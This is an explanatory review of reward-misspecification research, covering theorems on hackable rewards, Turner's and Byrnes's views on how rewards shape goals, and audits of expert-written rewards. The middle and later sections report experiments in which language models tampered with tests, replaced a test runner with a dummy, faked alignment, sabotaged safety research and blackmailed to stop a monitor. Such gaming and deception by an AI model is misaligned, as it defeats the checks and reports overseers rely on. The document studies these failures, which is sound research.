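The theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and actions, but nothing about how errors are distributed. It shows that if policies can act at random, a score is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same value.

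In the cleaning robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the reward is 1 point per room. This simplified reward does no harm if the robot picks a fixed set of rooms to clean, but it can if the robot chooses randomly. A plan to clean both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise do nothing, has an expected score of 1.2 and an expected true value of 1.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 1 and a true value of 2, so the worse plan gets the higher score.

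The general proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If policies are mapped by these frequencies, each reward function has one direction in which expected return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some step on the map raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is always available because policies that can choose actions at random fill the map without gaps. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't prevent this, because they still fill a region.

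Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial partner, a second reward function that ranks the policies differently but is still safe from hacking. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, is finite in these environments. This exception is hard to use, because the designers would have to know that their own score was one of the safe partners, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the goal they failed to write down.

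The theorem establishes that a bad step exists, but not that training will take it or that it will do much harm. The robot above lost only half a point. The definition of hackability also covers harmless disagreements, such as when the score undervalues brilliant behaviour that training would never discover. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does rule out a general assurance that raising an imperfect score can never hurt. Any assurance has to come from limits on which policies training can reach, or on how hard it optimises.

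### Treating means as ends

Some small mistakes in the score are much more dangerous than others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a common mistake, rewarding a step towards the goal as though it were valuable in itself. Designers often do this on purpose because rewards for intermediate steps speed up learning.

A designer can avoid the mistake when the goal is simple, as in chess. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that the designer can score only wins and losses and give every other position 0. The queen needs no reward of its own because a player protects it only to help win the game.

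The example in the 2025 paper has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Suppose the designers want to reward progress, so they give the halfway state +1 instead of −1, an error of 2 points on a scale that runs to 100. Completing the cycle earns about 0.99 per step under the new score, but waiting in the halfway state earns 1. The best policy under the new score is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

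The theorem covers a proxy that mixes the true reward with the *value* of each state, meaning the reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. However small the share of value, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of 3 percent is enough. Such a small share can do this because the halfway state is one step from the goal, so its value is very large.

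Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit some high-value states that yield well below the average reward. The boat race fits this pattern quite well because a boat can finish a race only once but can hit the same targets repeatedly. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed at the top.

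The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the pattern to be much more common, but they leave a general theorem to future work and say their exact definition of the mix is probably too strict for real settings. Their realistic cases are therefore only suggestive. In one, they imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The score rewards the therapist for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. Curing the patient would end the rewards, so the therapist keeps assigning short periods and never moves on to the longer ones that would help.

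### How much would a safe score have to contain?

Marklund and colleagues (2026) address the broader question of how much information about people's preferences a score must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider "consequentialist" scores, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. They point out that people need such scores to get an AI to do things that people don't know how to do themselves.

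The argument starts by contrasting incompetence with misdirected competence. An untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the images that score highest. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the levels of these two robots.

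Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe score must carry:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is a number close to zero that reflects how well an agent does when it maximises an arbitrary score. The term p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, using the outcome for which that chance is highest. A small p raises the minimum because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the score has to identify enough good outcomes for the agent to find one it can reach.

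The minimum depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly a hundred pages of plain text, which would be a lot to write by hand but not impossible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the grid agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe score might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

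The assumptions also matter. The theorem requires that:

- the designers fix the score before the agent learns about its environment;
- the agent then finds the policy that maximises that score;
- which outcomes are within reach has nothing to do with which are good;
- learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Human preferences have a lot of structure, and a short rule against disabling safety equipment marks an enormous number of outcomes as bad. Marklund and colleagues have a second theorem that groups equally good outcomes. They argue that the requirement could still be huge, but this assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If the agent can reach at least one outcome in most large groups, the requirement could be much smaller. The result is a good reason to doubt that a short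 fixed score is safe for an extremely capable agent, but it doesn't give a believable estimate of how long the score would have to be.

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a score with very little information can improve on the starting point if the designers limit the agent's capability by the right amount. The proof shows that a suitable score and limit exist, but not how to find them.

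### When people can still put it right

Imperfect scores have produced many useful systems, so something usually limits the effect of the errors. Often the search is weak, as in the upper rows of the table. Developers can also keep it weak on purpose, by penalising drift or stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that these two methods had about the same effect on the true score in their experiments, but warn that this may depend on the training settings.

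But to stop at the right moment, developers need to know when the true value starts to fall. Gao and colleagues could measure this because they had built an artificial judge. For learned rewards, Aouad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the amount of optimisation a set of comparisons can support grows with the logarithm of its size. The benefit grows even more slowly. By their formula, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. A hand-written score doesn't improve with data unless someone edits it, so people have to find its stopping point by checking the results.

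The other safeguard is repair. The boat's circling was obvious to anyone who watched, and it hurt nobody. In the 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch a score against any particular failure once they identify it. They worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. But designers don't need a complete list if they notice each failure while it is still easy to fix. Van Roy makes a similar point with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well. A system that keeps learning what people want, and asks when the stakes are high, doesn't need a perfect score at the start.

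A mistake in the score is found too late to repair if the first clear sign of it is the disaster itself. On the grid, the outage count may improve for years before the blackout. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true and proxy rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed with little warning, so a team that checked shortly before the collapse would have found nothing wrong. In the recommendation example, people's tastes have already changed by the time anyone corrects the algorithm. Byrnes worries that a capable enough agent might foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

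Wang and colleagues argue that when developers repeatedly update a model and its evaluator against each other, the two can end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Each patch removes the failures that people saw, and the ones they couldn't see remain. Patching can still help, but a long run without visible failures is weaker evidence of a good score than it appears, unless some of the checks have never been used in training.

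Most deployed models have also stopped learning, so the score no longer acts on them directly. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such frozen systems are safe. If a model has only kept the habits that its score strengthened, evaluators can hope to find and correct them. But a model that has come to pursue something like the score itself may find new ways to do so in situations nobody tested.

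## Does the score have to express the goal at all?

Researchers disagree about whether trained models come to pursue their score. Alex Turner argues that they mostly won't, so designers don't need a score that expresses what they want. If Turner is right, the premise that the goal enters through the score is overstated or false, and an imperfect score is less alarming than the theorems about maximising it suggest.

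### The chisel and the statue

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner starts from what the training algorithm does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, each update is roughly

change in weights = step size × return × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The score enters the formula only as a multiplier. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the score, let alone have it as a goal.

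In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and cans. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it could seize the button, but nothing in its training has strengthened an interest in buttons. Pressing the button itself would also train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up trash, which a robot that cares about trash has reason to avoid.

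Turner argues that selecting for high scores needn't produce models that pursue them, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with a high score. In the maze where every door was red, training favoured seeking reward, seeking doors and seeking red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who mainly try to do that.

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, uses this view to argue against a common alignment plan. The plan is to write a score that captures what people want, train on it, and get the model to care only about that score. Turner thinks the first and last steps are each extremely hard, perhaps harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

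The problem with the first step is that a model aiming for a high diamond score isn't aiming to make diamonds. Suppose the designers score each plan by how many diamonds a very clever person expects it to produce. A model that aims only for a high score will search for plans that fool that person, so the designers have built a system that works against their own checks. Turner is 95 percent confident that scores of this kind can be fooled. Researchers haven't managed to write a score that is safe to maximise even for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. Turner takes this as a sign that the method is at fault, since these goals are far simpler than human values.

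Turner compares the score to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Rewarding an intermediate step like this trapped the agent in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, but it doesn't harm the dog's training as long as the trainer stops giving the treat once the dog can do more. A score that misstates the goal can therefore still be useful at one stage of teaching it.

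The last step, making the model care only about its score, has no precedent in people. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends isn't trying to activate the brain's reward system, although past rewards helped form the soldier's loyalty. Turner contrasts this with a medical case from 1986. A woman with an electrode implanted in her brain for chronic pain found stimulating it intensely pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to keep doing it. On Turner's reading, she was maximising her brain's reward, and human values exist only because people don't generally do that.

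The human example shows that a learner can acquire decent values without adopting its reward as a goal. It is weaker evidence about how to build such a learner because, as a critic of the earlier essay pointed out, the brain does much more than reward learning.

### Does this make the problem easier?

One reader of the second essay accepted nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the score doesn't set the model's goals, designers have even less control over what they get and can infer little about the result from the recipe. That seems a fair description of the situation if Turner is right. In a dialogue within the essay, Turner agrees that people can control a reward function much better than the values a model learns from it. Turner says the bottleneck is learning to predict how a series of rewards turns into desires, but offers no method for doing so.

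The argument also depends on the learning algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note that the first essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Turner accepts that some algorithms will eventually maximise reward if the agent tries everything often enough. Such an agent would cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. But Turner argues that no real agent explores so thoroughly, because one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

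Language models raise a different difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards before they receive any. Turner wrote in 2022 that the analysis didn't yet cover this case, and he now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, partly for this reason. If a model already has thoughts about its score, training can strengthen them.

Critics in the discussion argued that training would tend to favor those thoughts. A model that aims for the score does as well as one that aims to complete the task when the score is accurate, and better when the score is mistaken. So even on Turner's account of how training works, a careless score gives reward-seeking an advantage that an accurate score would not.

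The practical disagreement may be smaller than the essays suggest. Turner reports in a footnote that Christiano, commenting on a draft, said the score only has to follow people's judgment closely enough, in the situations the system can reach, that the system can't predict where the two differ.

Turner wrote a dialogue with an imagined Evan Hubinger that reaches a similar conclusion, and Hubinger called it a reasonable representation. In the dialogue, a person watches an agent through a window and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The agent could fool the person with a fake display, and if every coin in training is gold, the reward doesn't distinguish gold coins from other metal discs. Neither flaw matters if the agent has come to care about gold coins. The imagined Hubinger accepts this in principle, but expects trainers to need further rewards to rule out silver coins,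 and possibly to discourage deception.

Skalse and colleagues use their theorem to draw the related conclusion that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to training rather than specifications to optimise.

### When the score is right and the model is wrong

Even a score that correctly expresses the intended goal can produce an agent that pursues a different one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have seen it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right.

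*Reward Function Design* explains how this can happen in an agent that plans. Byrnes describes systems that learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. The agent uses this estimate to choose a plan and receives the actual reward only after it has acted. Someone who refuses an addictive drug is acting on a low estimate, even though the drug would bring high reward. Because the person never takes the drug, that reward never changes the estimate.

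The same delay means that a correct reward can come too late. If an agent's estimate favours a plan to copy itself onto other computers, a later penalty will improve future estimates, but the copy will already exist. A plan to edit the reward function is worse, since it may also remove the penalty.

Making the agent's desires fit the reward more closely doesn't solve the problem. Byrnes describes training as sculpting, and thinks it can go too far or stop too soon. With too much sculpting, the agent's desires match the reward so closely that they include its mistakes. For instance, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may learn that kidnapping people's families is a good way to get positive feedback. With too little sculpting, the agent's desires depend on the order in which it happened to learn things and on how it extends half-formed ideas to new situations.

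The simplest compromise is to stop updating all the desires at a chosen time, which Byrnes considers too crude. Human compassion may show a subtler approach. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present, and that when they are absent, it keeps using this knowledge without updating it. This would let people keep caring about an absent friend, even when they could harm the friend without being found out. An AI that kept learning from a score based only on visible behaviour would learn that breaking rules unnoticed raises its score. The account of the brain is a hypothesis, and Byrnes offers no general solution to the trade-off.

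Turner and Byrnes agree that a model's desires can differ from its score, but Turner is more hopeful about using the difference. Turner wants good desires to form early and then resist change. For this to work, the right desires must form before the model learns the score's mistakes. Developers of language models can at least decide when training stops, but they can't yet choose which desires will have formed by then.

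### What models learn from a faulty score

Since 2025, researchers have tested what a language model learns when its training rewards cheating. It might learn only those particular cheats or learn to seek high scores in general, or its character might change in ways unrelated to scores. Researchers call the last of these *emergent misalignment*.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes, taken from the company's own training environments. The models learned about the loopholes either from their instructions or from synthetic documents (invented articles and papers) added to the training text. They could end the program with a success code before any test ran, create an object that counted as equal to anything, or alter the testing software to report failures as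 passes.

The models learned to cheat, and then also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations, where they cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three measures worked against this wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last measure, called *inoculation prompting*, the models still cheated, but this did not lead them to misbehave in other ways.

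If that result holds generally, it strongly supports Turner's view. The scoring rule and its loopholes stayed the same, but changing the instructions changed what the model learned from them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail, and its instructions described two ways to cheat. In some runs, they added that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging eight ratings of long conversations and the results of two staged temptations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In the other, it worked as a trading assistant and could invent a violation by a human colleague to get its own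 role expanded.

Models that learned to cheat without the extra instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models given the instruction also cheated, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to put the same message into the model before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this, since it defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating more than before. Yet after the same training it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it.

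A companion experiment supports the idea that associations matter. The researchers wrote another 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After training that rewarded cheating, the model that had read these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. The same training without the documents did not produce this change. The researchers had essentially chosen a side effect of the faulty score by changing what the model had read. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

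### Why the replications disagree

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. After being given synthetic documents and then trained, the smallest model framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials in one run and 39 percent in a second. Neither run exceeded 10 percent on the other tests.

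Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions on the smallest model, ranging from asking it to cheat to calling cheating misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six. The instructions that permitted or encouraged cheating produced the most misalignment on the two staged temptations, the reverse of Anthropic's result. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, and in the discussion of their post they agreed that it was hard to conclude much. These runs also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, and later runs suggested that this penalty might reduce misalignment.

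In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, the largest model Golechha and colleagues had used, on a more varied set of coding tasks. Without being told about the loopholes in advance, the models found many, including one the researchers thought they had ruled out. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On the six evaluations from the Anthropic study, both models scored close to zero for misalignment, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

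Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the opposite of inoculation, telling the model partway through training that cheating was terrible and evil. It briefly cheated less and then returned to its old rate, again with no wider misalignment. The model never mentioned the warning in its reasoning, so it may have learned to ignore the warning. If so, the warning couldn't have changed what cheating meant to the model.

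The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both models become broadly misaligned when trained directly on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, while their own models, which discovered cheats one by one, may have learned a set of techniques instead. This explanation fits the results of Jose and Stastny, but so does a more mundane one that Yudelson and Ivanov also raise, that their training was too short or poorly tuned.

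Relying on inoculation is also risky. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may behave well in standard tests but badly when a trigger is present.

The starting model matters for the narrower habit too. In Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez's *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that checked the answer. They learned to cheat when just 1 percent of the examples they were first trained on contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. The score rewarded tampering, but the models had already learned to try it from a few bad examples.

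### Do models think about the scorer?

Many recent models reason explicitly about how their work will be evaluated. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts them with older systems, which mostly found loopholes by accident. The newer models often work out what the evaluation checks and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps.

Yudelson and Ivanov saw this in GPT-OSS. In most of the attempts where it cheated, its reasoning covered how to solve the problem, then included a line like "but we can cheat", and then went through ways to cheat at length. Kimi cheated without ever stating that it would.

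Such reasoning doesn't establish what goal a model has. A model that alters the tests may be aiming for a high score, or it may have learned that passing tests is the task. To find out which, researchers need situations where the model could raise its score directly, without passing any tests. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, researchers led an earlier Claude model through a series of steps towards editing its own reward function, and it made the edit in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

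Yudelson and Ivanov tested their models on unfamiliar tasks to see whether they had a general drive for reward. The models sought reward more than before training, but unevenly. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that computed their reward. They usually didn't look very hard, though the few times a model found the file, it did exploit it. In other tasks, models tried the first trick they thought of and gave up, or misunderstood what would earn a reward. A model with a strong general drive for reward should have done better, unless it lacked the ability.

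How far cheating carries over also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### What the argument still needs

One possible argument against hand-written scores is that models pursue their score. If they do, a mistake in the score would be dangerous even if training never came across it, because the model would search for it later. Designers would need a score that stays safe however hard a model searches for mistakes. Current evidence for such a general drive is patchy, but deliberate cheating by models makes it harder to dismiss than it was in 2022.

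The argument can also rest on a weaker claim, that exploiting mistakes in the score during training leaves a model with habits. The experiments support this claim much better than the stronger one. Nearly every model that found a way to earn reward by cheating went on to cheat regularly, including models that showed no other sign of bad character. Under this weaker claim, the score's optimum doesn't have to be safe, but the score must be right about whatever the model actually tries in training, including cases the designers didn't think to check. That becomes harder to achieve as models get better at finding unusual solutions, even if no model ever pursues a high score for its own sake.

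The habits are only partly predictable from the score. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests will probably cheat on similar ones. But rewarding the same kind of cheating led to broad misalignment, almost none, or a preference for consequentialist ethics, depending on the model and what it had read or been told. So Turner is right that the score isn't the only source of a model's goals. But designers also have to write the instructions and documents, and these can backfire. Jose and Stastny wrote documents to make their model safer, but the documents made it worse while it appeared to agree with them.

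## How well do experts write reward functions?

If commercial pressure were the main reason for bad scores, researchers with no product to sell should write good ones. Two research groups with three members in common have checked this. One watched people write a reward for a toy problem, and the other audited published rewards for self-driving cars. More recently, researchers have begun to audit the tests, answer checkers and rubrics that people write for language models.

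### Four numbers for a toy problem

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could for a problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible, so the agent should go to the water and drink when it is thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat.

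Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 on every step without hunger and 0 on all others would have restated the aim, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added shaping, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. To check this, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its results with those of the best policy for the plain reward. A participant could therefore fail only because of a poor reward, not poor training. 83 percent of the rewards passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed with them as far apart as possible.

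The study defined "expert" broadly, including anyone who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and only one was a postdoctoral researcher. The results therefore describe people who understand reinforcement learning but mostly haven't made a career of it. The sample is also small, so 14 passes out of 30 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 30 to 64 percent.

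Participants also had only an hour. The software put food and water in new corners each time a participant trained a new agent. A third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who tried only three placements had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing this arrangement. Some of the failures may reflect which placements a designer happened to see. This pattern led Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal instead of a definition of it. But lack of time can't explain the needless shaping, because restating the aim would have been quicker.

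### Ranking moments instead of adding them up

Participant P25 first set the rewards for the best and worst situations, giving 1, the maximum, for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. P25 considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. These values rank individual moments reasonably, but Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

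The rough calculation below shows how this happens, using illustrative numbers that don't come from the study. It gives the average reward per step over a long run for an agent that heads back to the water as soon as it becomes thirsty.

| What the agent does | P25's reward | Plain reward (1 when not hungry) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 0.18 | 0 |
| Fetches food 3 steps away | 0.32 | 0.53 |
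| Fetches food 5 steps away | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Fetches food 9 steps away | −0.08 | 0.23 |

An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty for 10 steps on average, then both hungry and thirsty for one step before it drinks again. It earns (10 × 0.3 − 1) / 11, or about 0.18 per step. If the food is nine steps away, an average round trip takes about 17 steps. The agent earns about 5.4 points during the 3.5 steps when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and the 6.5 steps when it is only hungry. But it loses more than that during the 6.7 steps when it is both hungry and thirsty, mostly on the walk back to the water.

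Booth and colleagues used two sizes of grid. In the smaller one, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so P25's reward works in the easiest layout and fails in the hardest. In the larger one, even the shortest distance is 5 steps, which is too far for the reward to work.

At nine steps, the −1 does more than the 0.3 to discourage fetching food, although the −1 looks sensible and the 0.3 rewards the agent for going hungry. Changing only the −1 to 0 would put fetching food slightly ahead of staying, at 0.31 per step against 0.27. If only the 0.3 were changed to 0, staying would still be better, at −0.09 against −0.20, because the −1 falls mostly on the walk back. One participant, P5, noticed this and remarked that the agent would be penalised "on the way back" to the water.

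In the transcripts, 83 percent of participants talked about rewards as P25 did, as a way to rank how good each situation was. Only about 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises that total. Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main cause of the invalid rewards. It can't be the whole explanation, because at least nine of the 25 people who ranked situations still submitted a reward that worked in the hardest layout.

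In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on avoiding such errors, Knox asks whether the word "reward" contributes to them. The word does suggest a treat for good behaviour more than a term in a sum. The lecture gives an even simpler case, in which an agent has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. If a designer gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. If every step until arrival scores −1 instead, the total is the negative of the time taken, so the agent can improve it only by getting there sooner.

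### Tuning until the agent behaves

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, the cycle of training, watching and correcting that Byrnes describes. This method is good at removing obvious failures, but the resulting reward may suit one training set-up while misstating the task, or may stop working when the algorithm changes.

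Booth and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters by training agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty, then changing one setting and training again. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the score was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. With one reward, agents spent more than four times as much time without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

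Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice on at least one algorithm. In the most striking case, an early attempt by participant P20 gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training with one algorithm, while the reward function P20 submitted gave about 1,000.

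Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test for it was easy to fail. The discarded reward had to win by only 20,000 steps out of a theoretical million, and it could win on an algorithm the participant had never used. The 68 percent figure is therefore better evidence that a reward's performance depends on the algorithm than that the participants chose badly. Among 107 rewards that participants had tried, the plain reward was best for two of the four algorithms.

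Designers can also use trial and error without these problems. Knox and colleagues approve of using it to tune a separate shaping reward while the real reward stays fixed, and they accept it when designers learn something about what they want by watching the agent. It is a problem when designers change the definition of the task just because another definition is easier for the agent to learn.

### Nineteen rewards for self-driving cars

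Hungry Thirsty has a known right answer, but most real tasks don't. For driving, a reward has to combine safety, speed, comfort, fuel, the law and the interests of people outside the car. Knox and colleagues audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from specialist driving venues. They examined 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 described its training problem completely, so they did this mostly by writing to the authors.

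They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | A plainly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward makes driving worthwhile at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
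| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | One clear example, none catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward to help the agent | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

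Some of these results depend on judgment. Knox and colleagues call their search for missing attributes "highly subjective" because it uses their own list of what matters in driving. The shaping result is firmer. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another rewarded a racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and its authors noticed that this kept the car from taking the best line. Methods exist for adding shaping without changing the best policy, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaping mentioned one.

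The check on preference order compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher.

Knox's lecture gives a simple example of a reward function that scores crashing above staying parked. A car gets 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. One of the audited rewards, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 501 points under this reward.

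Training on these rewards can still favour a car that avoids crashing. The CARLA reward gives about 1,003 points for completing the trip, and a car that crashes loses the second half of them. The fault matters when a car can't drive safely, because the seven faulty rewards would score a car that crashed on every trip above one that stayed parked.

### How many crashes does a reward allow?

The other two rewards scored a crash below staying parked, so there is some crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. To find it, call the returns for a successful trip, a parked car and a crash halfway S, I and C. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and parking score equally when

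p·S + (1 − p)·C = I

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

p / (1 − p) = (I − C) / (S − I)

The top of the fraction on the right is how much worse a crash is than staying parked, and the bottom is how much better a successful trip is. A trip that ends in a crash also covers half its distance, so

km per crash = trip length × [(I − C) / (S − I) + 0.5]

Suppose a designer gives 1 point per kilometre and −100 for a crash, which looks severe. On a 10 km trip, S is 10, I is 0 and C, for a crash halfway, is 5 − 100 = −95. Driving then scores the same as staying parked if the car completes 9.5 trips per crash, which comes to 100 km including the half trip that ends in the crash. A car that crashes once every 101 km therefore scores better than a parked one. At 1 point per kilometre, the penalty equals the number of kilometres per crash at which the two scores match, whatever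 the trip length, so a penalty of 100,000 works out at one crash per 100,000 km.

One of the two better rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing earns 0.8, waiting until time runs out earns −1, and a crash earns −10.1. Crossing therefore breaks even with waiting at about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards has a break-even point of one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

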